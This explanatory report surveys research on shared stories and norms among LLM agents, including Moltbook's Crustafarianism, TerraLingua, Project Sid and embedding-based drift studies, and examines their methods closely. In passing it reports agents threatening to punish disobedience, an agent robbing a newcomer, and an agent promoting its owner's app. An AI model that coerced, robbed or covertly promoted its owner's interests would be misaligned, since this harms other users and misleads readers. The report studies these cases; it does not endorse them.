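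In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander compared this with an image model copying its own pictures repeatedly until they turn into caricatures. On this view, the model has a slight bias towards warmth and wonder, which builds up as each reply adds a little more of both to the previous one. The explanation fits the results from transmission chains, but it does not predict which slight bias will come to dominate.

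Conversations between later models ended up on different topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 conversations per model, again with 30 turns each. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and about 35 per cent of those between copies of Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most common topic was whether the two copies were merely performing, at about 46 per cent. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was the conversation itself, at about 50 per cent.

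The bliss pattern also appears in other companies' models, not only Anthropic's. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven recent models talk to themselves for 60 messages, five times each. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort every conversation into phases, the last two of which counted as bliss. Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached those phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

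### The same story without contact

The two copies in each of these conversations influenced each other, since every reply continued the other's text. But Anthropic's 200 conversations were isolated from one another, and most still ended in similar ways. Someone who found 200 separate groups of agents all speaking of eternal oneness might well conclude that a creed had spread from group to group. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the bliss pattern in four models from four different companies, so agents would not need to share a model for their conversations to end alike.

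How strongly a match between two agents' stories suggests copying depends on how often an agent would produce the same thing alone. Similarity by itself therefore does not show that agents have a culture they learned from one another. Suppose that 60 per cent of isolated agents, when asked for a legend about the museum's lost entries, write about a flood. If one agent tells a flood legend, a second agent that copies it faithfully is certain to match, but one working independently would still match 60 per cent of the time. The match therefore multiplies the odds of copying over coincidence by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7. If both legends also mention a village that only one isolated agent in a thousand would have come up with, that detail multiplies the odds by 1,000.

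The village must also be absent from the instructions and events that both agents saw. A place name would be a good detail to look for, since the city's name was the only item that survived in every run of Ghafouri and Ferrara's news chain. Tone would be a poor choice because many of these chains end up as calm, warm and moderately confident prose, whatever they start from.

Shared stories can still depend on more than the model. An attractor for tone can leave the plot unchanged. The rephrased letter to the former friend became polite but was still about the quarrel. With conformist copying, a group's early history can determine which of several equally easy versions becomes dominant.

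### What happens when models mix

If each model has its own attractors, a conversation between two different models can show whether they influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, first against a copy of themselves and then against other models. They turned each reply into an embedding and compared where the debates ended.

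Models that debated themselves moved away from a common starting point and into regions of their own. The more convincing evidence for this is that repeated runs returned to similar regions, and that the models still separated when nobody assigned them a side. The researchers also cite a separation score above 1 for every model, but their definition of the score guarantees this, and even two identical clouds of points would score 2.

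For the mixed debates, Ko and Geiping calculated how much closer the two models ended up than they would have been after debating themselves:

contraction = 1 − (distance in the mixed debate) / (distance after separate debates)

Across 17 pairs, the models closed an average of 23.6 per cent of the gap between them. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68 per cent, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly further apart. Some of this closeness is expected, because any two replies in one conversation respond to the same points, but some models also moved more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only about a quarter. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation it is in, and models that debated it began to do so more as well.

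This counts as influence by comparison with the debates in which each model faced a copy of itself, which show what it does without its partner. Most models also moved in directions that led neither to their own usual region nor to their partner's, so the outcome was not a simple average of the two. Ordinary variation between replies would account for part of this movement.

Transmission chains that mix models produce similar results. When Perez and colleagues alternated Mistral-7B with Llama 3 8B, the attractor was often, but not always, between those of the two models. Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that some sentences still recurred. A mixed population may therefore have attractors of its own, which testing each model separately would not reveal.

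Agents can also come to sound alike without agreeing. Ko and Geiping gave the debaters a questionnaire about their position after each turn. GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, and Gemini and Qwen models tended to soften their position, whichever side they were on. Grok 4.1 wrote more and more like its opponents but kept its original position.

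## Who writes the lore that agent groups produce

In a transmission chain, the researcher writes the first text and knows which model wrote each later one. On a public site, a reader sees only a post under an agent's name, and the words may be those of the agent's owner. The first premise, that the group itself produced the narrative, is therefore hard to check in the best-known cases. Their lore could have five origins:

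- A person writes it and posts it under an agent's name.
- A person seeds it, and agents spread it in their own words.
- The platform suggests it, in instructions that every agent reads.
- It comes from the model prior, so an agent would write much the same without any contact.
- It arises from interaction, as agents respond to one another's texts.

One story can have several of these origins. A person might write the first line of a legend that agents then rewrite with a different plot.

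### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents may post, opened at the end of January 2026. Its members run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each has a SOUL.md file that describes its personality and a SKILL.md file, supplied by the platform, that explains how to use the site. At intervals of four hours or more, the harness wakes the agent and shows it recent posts, and the model decides whether to write something. OpenClaw's developers call this cycle the heartbeat. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes the site as a giant scratchpad that agents share and could use to influence newcomers.

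One of these agents, RenBot, announced a religion called Crustafarianism. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) recounts its scripture, which turns the loss of context into a myth. In the myth, an agent first lived in "one brittle shell", its context window. When the shell cracked, the agent's identity scattered, until a being called the Claw taught it to molt, meaning to discard stale information and keep what is true. RenBot added five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses. Some verses, such as "Praise the bug report", could also serve as advice to programmers. The Church of Molt claims 1,061 adherents on its website.

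The molting and claw imagery in the agents' religion could have come from the names Moltbook and OpenClaw. Those names would have been in the context of a model asked to write such a religion, and a person writing it would have seen them on the screen.

People had the means to write such posts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarises what outside investigators found in the first days. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts ran its 1.5 million registered agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that the open database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that had never existed. Owners could also influence their agents less directly. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes a prominent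 agent, Eudaemon_0, that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents and preferred an app made by its own human user.

### Reading authorship from the clock

Li tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners' by looking at when they posted. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person sends prompts at odd moments. The measure is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

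coefficient = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (mean gap)

Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Another agent's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.8 and the coefficient is 1.44. Li rated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

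The data covered 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had made the five posts that the measure requires. The measure classified 15.3 per cent of these agents as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

But an agent can post irregularly without any help from a person. The heartbeat only wakes it, and the model may then decide not to post. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, the coefficient is

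√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. It would have to post at more than three quarters of them to count as autonomous. If it also posts in bursts, for instance because there is more to reply to on some days, it can easily score above 1.

A long break has a larger effect. Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach and came back on 3 February. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with ten such gaps and one of 68 hours across the shutdown, would have a coefficient of 1.9, well inside the human-influenced range. A 44-hour break would still give 1.5. Li reports removing gaps of under a second but does not mention removing the shutdown gap. The problem affects only agents that posted both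 before and after the shutdown, but their ratings are very weak evidence of whether a human influenced them.

It also weakens the main check on the method. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that people who were prompting their agents came back first, which would confirm that the measure detects people. But an agent that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it would look irregular because of the long gap alone. A quick return also shows only that the owner was paying attention. Elsewhere in the paper, Li reports that the share of regular agents rose to 47.9 per cent in the days after the restart and attributes this to their not needing to be reconnected, which is hard to reconcile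 with his explanation of the early returns.

Regular timing is not good evidence of autonomy either. The agents rated as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, roughly once every two hours, although SKILL.md sets a minimum of four hours between visits. Some of them may have been simple scripts on a timer. Four other accounts produced about a third of all comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to a single operator.

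Li did not know the true author of any post, so the ratings' error rate is unknown. Even a perfect rating would show only who chose when to post. For example, if an owner types "post something" at midnight, the timing is irregular, but the model still writes the post.

### Where six viral themes began

To trace six themes that had made headlines, Li then found the earliest post containing certain keywords for each theme and rated the account behind it. Li also counted a theme as human-seeded if its share of posts fell by more than half after the restart, assuming that it had needed people to keep it going.

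| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the restart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold | human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | human-seeded |
| "My human" | not rated | 3.9-fold | suggested by the platform |
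| Secret languages | not rated | 1.6-fold | unclear |

No theme began with an account rated as autonomous, and Li treats this as the paper's most important result. But only four of the accounts that started themes had a rating, and few accounts overall count as autonomous. The chance that four rated accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent.

The falls in popularity also have several possible explanations. Five of the six themes fell by more than half, including the one that the platform had suggested. Novelty may have worn off, or different agents may have returned. Casual social posts fell by 60 per cent over the same period while technical ones rose by a third, so a theme could shrink even if nobody stopped promoting it. The earliest post to match a keyword is not necessarily the source of later ones. For consciousness, the earliest match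 was an essay on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

The origin of "my human" is the best documented. SKILL.md suggested that agents share something they had "helped your human with today", and the phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown. An observer unaware of the file might have taken the phrase for a convention the agents developed among themselves. Posts that closely followed the file's suggestions made up only 2.5 per cent of the total but received about five times as many upvotes as the others.

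The evidence does not establish who wrote the lore of Crustafarianism. Li reads the founding post, with its offer of 63 remaining "Prophet seats", as typical of human humour, but a language model could easily have written that line too. There is better evidence against a group origin. About 91 per cent of posts on the six themes started new threads, and only 9 per cent were replies. Across the whole site, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time. Agents can build on a story without replying to it, but there was little of the back-and-forth in which a group might work out a creed.

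Li also estimated how quickly a person's influence fades as agents reply to one another. In threads started by irregular accounts, the average length fell from 119 words in the first post to 16 at the second level of replies. In threads started by regular accounts, it fell from 67 to 38. Curves fitted to figures like these gave half-lives of 0.58 and 0.72 reply levels. But a short reply can still pass on an idea, so these half-lives describe message length better than influence.

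None of this shows whether reading Crustafarian posts changed an agent, which would take records of the same agents before and after.

### What agents add to a planted belief

When researchers plant a belief themselves, they know where it came from and can study what the agents do with it. In *Project Sid*, Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024) put 500 agents into the video game Minecraft for two and a half hours. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their prompts described them as passionate believers who were determined to convert others and had a talent for linking the faith to whatever interested the listener. The other agents had randomly generated personalities.

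Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it had said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, but the rule never removed an agent from the count, so the total number of converts could not fall. An agent that rejected Pastafarianism by name would count as a direct convert, and one that mentioned having spaghetti for dinner would count as an indirect one. The agents did add something of their own, since their plans came to include pasta-themed gatherings with storytelling, which the priests' prompts do not mention. The researchers did not measure whether converts acted differently, although they did measure actions when they studied the agents' response to tax rules.

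A belief planted in *TerraLingua*, a simulated world created by the company Cognizant, changed much more. Cognizant opened a version of this world to the public in the summer of 2026. Its *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) reports that staff planted a satirical scripture with six commandments on how to make web pages rank well with language models. Only eight agents read the original. Later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices, and one sect taught that mentioning mercy raised a page's ranking by 68 per cent. Then 675 agents that called themselves Destroyers deleted 98.6 per cent of the texts. What remained included three rules: tell the truth, show your work and respect consent.

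People supplied the first text, and agents added the sects and the purge. The final rules may strongly reflect the models' training, because developers train assistant models to value honesty and consent. Texts that people introduced did not always spread. Only five agents read the *Rubaiyat* of Omar Khayyam when a person introduced it, although one family of agents had by then turned poetry into a tradition that produced nearly 6,000 poems. The founder of that family had a name but no personality instructions.

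The purge is one of the few cases in which lore accompanies a recorded action. An agent in TerraLingua can do only one thing per time step, and the Destroyers used theirs to delete scripture. However, Cognizant does not describe a comparison world without the scripture or say how often the same agents deleted other texts. Members of the public can also send in their own agents, so owners' instructions may have shaped some of the events. An agent that robbed a newcomer on its first day was called bad_troll, so whoever named it may have had this in mind.

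The developers of SpaceMolt, an online space game for AI agents, planted a puzzle quest called "The Array" about an unexplained relic in a distant star system, Notebookcheck reports. At least 20 players had to take part at some point. According to Gizmodo's *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion*, agents apparently thought the 20 players had to take part at the same time, and combined this mistake with lore that another agent had written about the quest. The result was the Cult of the Signal, whose members are supposed to gather at the relic in large numbers.

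A shared mistake is better evidence of contact between agents than a shared lobster, because nothing in the rules should lead agents to the mistake. But agents running on the same model might misread a sentence in the same way without ever meeting. Owners may also coach their agents in this game, so a person could have encouraged the cult at any point.

The size of the cult is unclear too. Notebookcheck writes that around 700 agents founded it, but SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) gives 700 as the number online at any one time, and adds that many of the 3,400 registered agents belong to the same people. Gizmodo doesn't say how many agents travelled to the relic. Even if many did, an agent that thinks a quest needs 20 players at once has a good reason to go there without believing in the cult.

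### Lore that nobody planted

Agents in the Minecraft towns also talked about topics other than Pastafarianism. Ecology often came up in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater, and these topics rose and fell at different times. Ahn and colleagues conclude that each town passed on its own culture. Agents in the countryside produced fewer such themes per head, which fits the idea that themes depend on contact between agents. But the themes include community gardens, meditation circles and talent shows, which a model would probably suggest for any friendly village. The random personalities also gave each town a different mix of agents from the start. The experiment was run only once and had no isolated agents for comparison, so it is unclear how much the conversations contributed.

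Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, tried harder to separate the model prior from the group's own lore. Three agents shared a store of text entries and could send one another messages. Their system prompt was "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!", and at each of 100 cycles they received only the cycle's number and an instruction to continue their work. They kept no context from one cycle to the next. After about three cycles, letters and digits in a stored entry began to change at random, and after about 16 the program deleted the entry. A name could last longer only if an agent read it in time and wrote it down again.

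The researchers ran two mixes of models five times each. One mix had two copies of Kimi K2 and one of Gemini 3 Flash, and the other replaced one copy of Kimi K2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each run produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words. Some invented names stayed in use for almost the whole run, many times longer than any entry could last.

Jones and Hauert treated terms that appeared in more than one run as likely products of the models, and terms that appeared in only one, such as "Ghost-Orchard" and "Aura-Polis", as that group's own. Ten runs are few for this purpose. If a model would use a name in one run out of ten anyway, the chance that the name turns up in exactly one of ten runs is

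10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

so many names that look unique could still come from the model.

The models' preferences showed even before the agents had read anything in a given cycle. Agents sometimes tried to open entries without checking whether they existed. Claude and Kimi guessed sensible names such as "current_task", while Gemini guessed "dream_log" and "Project:Echoes of the Void". The prompt also influenced the genre. When the researchers replaced "Explore and play!" with "Research create play!", the agents tended to start on project management or imitation academic papers.

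No one planted any of the names, and the agents clearly kept them going, but it is less clear that this required a group. Jones and Hauert report no runs with a lone agent, which could have preserved names in its own notes in the same way. They also did not vary the rate of decay, so they cannot say whether decay caused the agents to maintain their lore. The agents' only actions were reading, writing and sending messages. Groups did differ in how they managed the store, with some adding to a few long entries and others starting new ones each cycle, but the researchers did not test whether the stories influenced this.

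An older experiment did include a condition without contact. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares for 100 steps. All ran on a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and began with no personality or memories. At each step, each agent wrote a message to any others within five squares, updated a summary of its situation and chose a move.

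The agents soon wrote about things that were not there. At step 4, one mentioned a nearby cave system, and others in its cluster took up the idea. Agents in another cluster came to share the ideas of a hidden treasure and a strange pattern of trees. By the end, one agent's summary described an alliance searching for the treasure. Hashtags spread in a similar way. Agent 0 wrote "#cooperation" at step 1, agent 1 adopted it, and agent 8 began to use it after joining them.

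Caves and treasure are standard material for adventure stories, so the model probably supplied them. But one cluster of agents wrote about caves and another about treasure, which suggests that contact between agents influenced which of the two an agent wrote about. In ten further runs in which agents exchanged no messages, hashtags disappeared quickly, which also suggests that contact had kept them in use.

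Takata and colleagues also measured how often agents chose to stay where they were. Agents rarely stayed put when they could not exchange messages and often did when they could, though less often if messages reached very far. Contact therefore changed how the agents moved, but it is unknown whether the stories about the cave or the treasure played any part, because an agent in conversation may stay put whatever the topic. A fairer test of the stories would let agents exchange messages but remove every mention of treasure.

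### Texts that outlive their authors

In the original *TerraLingua* experiments, run before the world opened to the public, no one planted a text. Each run began with 20 agents that had to find food, could have offspring and lived for at most 100 time steps. The agents produced written objects called artifacts, and any agent that came across one could edit or destroy it. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

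At step 2603 of one run, an agent wrote an artifact ordering all beings to report to a certain square. In another artifact, at step 2664, an agent wrote that agents should pursue their own goals. A "final call for independence" followed at step 2707. The agent that wrote the first order must have been dead by then, but at step 2790 an agent again threatened to punish disobedience. Offspring inherit their parent's personality but not its memories, so the dispute could continue only through texts and messages.

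A text that rejects mandates makes little sense without a mandate to reject, so this lore seems to have arisen from interaction. The model also contributed a familiar plot, rebels against a central command, and the researchers contributed by including a personality score for dominance in each agent's prompt.

To test the artifacts' effect, the researchers also ran a version in which agents could write artifacts but not see them afterwards. Across five runs, these groups divided their work less and were more aggressive than groups in any other condition. Generosity fell, and new artifacts no longer built on old ones, but the populations lasted longer than in the standard version.

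Access to shared texts changed behaviour in this experiment, but it is hard to attribute the change to the lore, for two reasons. First, Claude models assigned labels such as "altruism" by reading the agents' logs, which contain messages as well as moves, so a group that talked about generosity might score higher without giving more. Second, hiding every artifact removed lists of food locations as well as manifestos, and agents that didn't know where to find food might well share less and steal more even if the manifestos had no effect on them.

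## Whether agents on Moltbook came to write like their society

If a shared narrative influences an agent, it should eventually change what that agent writes. Moltbook is the largest public record of agents reading and answering one another, and two early studies of it seem to disagree about whether this happened. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents kept writing much as before, regardless of what they commented on or how others voted. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that agents respond strongly to votes, converge on the norms of their communities and drift from their declared personas.

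### Measuring drift

Li, Li and Zhou define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any change due to the agent's own drift or outside events. If an agent changes its topics because its owner edited a file, that does not count. They tested for socialization in 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 8 February 2026, after removing any post that appeared more than 1,000 times.

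They compared posts using embeddings, which here are lists of 384 numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow whose direction reflects the meaning of the text. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, it is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

For each agent with at least ten posts, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the earlier half of its posts and those of the later half. Two formulas then describe how the agent changed:

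drift = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

movement towards society = cos(late average, society's average) − cos(early average, society's average)

Society's average is the mean of all posts in the data. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, one for software tools and one for the nature of memory. (The numbers in real embeddings have no such labels.) An agent starts at (1, 0) and ends at (0.8, 0.6), while society's average points along (0.6, 0.8). Then

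drift = 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.2

movement = (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) = 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36

A second agent that starts at the same point but ends at (0.8, −0.6) has the same drift of 0.2. Its movement is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so it has come to write less like its society.

Agents' writing on Moltbook showed no overall movement towards the society's average. Individual agents were as likely to move away from it as towards it, and the directions in which they drifted had almost nothing in common.

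The drift itself was modest, and it was smaller for agents that posted more, which Li, Li and Zhou interpret as inertia. Much of that difference may be arithmetic, because averages of small samples differ by chance. Take an agent that never changes, and whose posts have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another. The averages of two halves with n posts each then have a similarity of about

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/n)

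This gives a drift of 0.17 for an agent with ten posts in total and 0.02 for one with a hundred, so the more active agent looks steadier even though neither has changed.

### Votes and comments

Agents might also learn from approval. To test this, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's history into windows of ten posts. In each window they averaged the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the next ten posts came closer to either group:

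net progress = (increase in distance from low-scoring posts) − (increase in distance from high-scoring posts)

Distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A positive value means the agent shifted towards what others had liked. The researchers then shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation to get the values expected if votes had no effect. The real and shuffled values had almost the same distribution, centred on zero.

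The last test looked at what happened after an agent commented on a post:

change after commenting = (similarity of its next 20 posts to that post) − (similarity of its previous 20 posts to that post)

As a baseline, the researchers repeated the calculation with a random post from the same day that the agent had not commented on. If the whole site was discussing the same news, this baseline would shift too. The values were again centred on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline. Both tests gave the same result when they compared short word sequences instead of embeddings.

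These results are good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have been missed, because Li, Li and Zhou compare overlapping distributions and give no margin of error for the average difference. The votes may also have given agents little to learn from. The median post in a later, larger dataset had a score of 0, so the "high-scoring" and "low-scoring" posts would be tied in many windows. Agents may not have seen their scores either, since Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads.

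The commenting test has a different problem. MoltNet's data contain about three comments for every post, so at that ratio an agent would comment about 60 times while writing its next 20 posts. The effect of any one post it commented on would have to stand out from the effects of all the others. Few agents had written the 40 posts needed to fill both 20-post windows.

### Profiles, formats and complaints

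Feng and colleagues followed 148,335 agents until 28 February. They first measured how similar each post and comment was to its author's persona, meaning the description on the agent's public profile. As a chance baseline, they paired texts with the profiles of random agents and set a threshold that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. When texts were paired with their own authors' profiles, 5.83 per cent of posts and 11.03 per cent of comments exceeded the threshold. Posts therefore matched their authors' profiles hardly more often than random pairs did. However, the researchers apparently used one threshold for posts and comments together, so the chance rate for posts alone may differ from 5 per cent.

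Agents whose posts match their profiles poorly may still be following their instructions, because a separate file defines the agent. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week and varied their settings. When they changed only SOUL.md, the personality file, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261, for one told to explain things. The average ranged from 96 to 216 words when they changed the model, and from 66 to 93 when they changed the rules and memory settings. Each setting had only one agent, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

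Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between an agent's texts and its profile fell from 0.509 after the first day to 0.476 after the seventh. Both values are close to 0.49, the median for random pairs. Influence from other agents could explain the fall, but so could self-introductions. Every new agent joins a forum called "introductions" by default, and an agent that describes itself on the first day and then turns to other subjects would show the same decline even if it had read nothing.

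Feng and colleagues also looked for shared ways of writing in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts, showed the ten most typical of each group to a language model, and asked whether the posts followed a format specific to the community, such as a required prefix. At least one group followed such a format in 130 of the communities. This is evidence of recurring formats, but the agents may not have learned them from one another. One owner may run many agents with the same instructions, and a script will repeat a format indefinitely.

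Agents' objections to a breach are better evidence of a norm. In early February, agents flooded Moltbook with posts containing only a few lines of code for creating tokens of mbc-20, a site-made currency. These made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in the dataset. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and classed 305 of them as complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the tokens but had received no token posts themselves.

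That is one complaint for about every 2,000 token posts. Nobody checked whether complaints made agents stop. A model trained as an assistant might also object to a page full of code without having learned a rule from anyone. Showing such a page to agents that had never visited the site would test this. Other forms of disapproval were rare. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

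### Before and after the most popular post

MoltNet's main evidence that rewards change what agents post comes from 9,214 agents with a profile and at least three posts. Feng and colleagues identified each agent's most upvoted post and compared the posts before it with those after it. The posts' average similarity to the agent's profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and similarity fell for 71 per cent of the agents.

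But similarity to the profile was falling anyway, as the seven-day figures show, and the comparison does not subtract that decline. Splitting an agent's posts at any point would therefore tend to show lower similarity in the later ones. A fairer test would be to repeat the calculation with a randomly chosen post from each agent and check whether similarity fell more after the popular post.

The token flood could also produce the fall. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 token posts, 96 per cent of that day's total, and Feng and colleagues do not mention leaving them out of this comparison. Suppose that token posts have a similarity of 0.05 to a typical profile and that an agent's other posts stay at 0.345. If 30 per cent of its later posts are about tokens, its average is

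0.7 × 0.345 + 0.3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.257

which is almost exactly the observed value. Votes would have played no part in it.

The claim that agents post more after a success has a similar weakness. For agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval), about 60 per cent of posts came after their most popular one, and this share fell to about 35 per cent for agents with little karma. The low figure may reflect short histories, since if an agent has written only three posts, on average a third of them come after one picked at random. The high figure may reflect the site's early boom, when more agents were around to vote.

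The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. MoltNet measures distance from an agent's own profile, whereas Li, Li and Zhou measure closeness to society and to the posts that others liked. An agent can move away from its profile without moving towards other agents, like the one that ended at (0.8, −0.6). The studies also cover different periods. Li, Li and Zhou's data end on 8 February, the day before the flood peaked. Their test is better for judging whether votes pull an agent's writing towards what others approve of, because it has a baseline.

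### What an embedding can miss

Both studies used the same small embedding model, which responds mainly to what a text is about. "After the flood, no agent should delete an entry alone" and "After the flood, any agent may delete an entry alone" would probably get very similar embeddings, although they recommend opposite things. If an agent adopted a creed but kept posting about databases, its average embedding would hardly change.

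An agent can also appear to have drifted when its owner has only switched it to a wordier model. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), who used a larger embedding model, warn in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* that distance between embeddings depends on topic, genre, length and a model's typical phrasing.

The null results therefore concern topics and wording. To detect a change in belief, researchers would have to ask agents the same questions before and after exposure, or have readers judge what position each post expresses.

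Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents recognised the same influential members and notable posts by publishing 45 posts asking them for recommendations. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid references, which were inconsistent with one another. This suggests that agents recognised few of the same members and posts, but the 30 posts without comments are weak evidence of what agents would have said in reply.

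### Longer records

Early findings about Moltbook may reflect the conditions of its launch more than the behaviour of an established society. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and collected almost 4.2 million posts. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 and later fell to less than a tenth of that. Some patterns from the first weeks, such as the exact distribution of comments per post, did not last. Spam also complicates counts of interactions, since fewer than 1 per cent of posts contained about half of all stored comments.

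Lai and colleagues examined 30,076 regularly active agents in data up to mid-June. They measured how much an agent's posts and comments in one week differed from each other, and how far each text was from its five nearest neighbours by other agents. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance between its own texts fell by 0.013 a week from about 0.49, and the distance to its neighbours fell by 0.0024 a week from about 0.32. Reddit users, measured in the same way, showed neither decline.

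Agents clearly began to repeat themselves, but their writing became only very slightly more like their neighbours'. When Lai and colleagues compared agents of different ages in the same calendar week, which removes the effect of site-wide changes, the increase in similarity to neighbours was no longer statistically clear. Only 45 per cent of agents moved closer to their neighbours. An agent's writing can also become less varied without any influence from others, as happens when a model repeatedly continues its own text.

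Individual communities became more distinct. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 forums over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in 8, while the site as a whole grew more diverse. The forums' vocabularies also became more different from one another. Someone comparing the first and last weeks of a converging forum might conclude that its members had learned to talk alike.

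Li, Han and colleagues looked separately at agents active in at least ten of the weeks. If members gradually adapt, these agents should converge most, but they did not converge. Newcomers already resembled the forum they chose. Their first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to its average post, compared with 0.34 for a random other forum. Agents that wrote like their forum also stayed a little longer, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

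A forum can therefore develop its own style when its members change, even if no agent changes what it writes. If six of ten agents write about regulation and four tell jokes, replacing three of the joke-tellers with agents that write about regulation raises the share writing about regulation from 60 to 90 per cent.

The size of this sorting effect is uncertain. An agent that has written about cybersecurity will naturally post in the cybersecurity forum, so some similarity on arrival is expected. Zerhoudi and colleagues found much less sorting by topic across the whole site, with every topic appearing in roughly equal proportions in 92.5 per cent of communities. Sorting may be confined to the busier, specialised forums that Li, Han and colleagues selected from more than 8,000.

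Their test would also miss adaptation by an agent that reads the forum, imitates it in its first post and retains nothing. Such an agent would look compatible on arrival and would not become more similar over time, because it would start afresh at each visit. Ruling this out would require knowing what the agent had in its context before that first post.

### Owners and the platform

People caused some of the changes in agents' writing. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of unusually distinctive agents, and 50 of them had changed their agent's setup. About two thirds made changes at least weekly. One owner they interviewed had assigned his agent the topic of food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened the topic to finance. A comparison of embeddings of the agent's posts would show this change as drift.

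In the same survey, 34 of 50 owners said other agents' reactions influenced their agent quite a bit or a great deal. These are the impressions of people who chose to take part, but they point to an indirect route for that influence, in which an owner reads the replies and then edits the agent's files.

The platform could change the behaviour of thousands of agents at once. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of its instruction files to identify six changes in the first 40 days. New limits on posting had an immediate effect. Agents ignored gentler advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the platform added it to the checklist they followed at every visit. A redesign of that checklist in early March halved the number of daily posts. Researchers who compare agents before and after such a change may attribute the platform's effects to the society.

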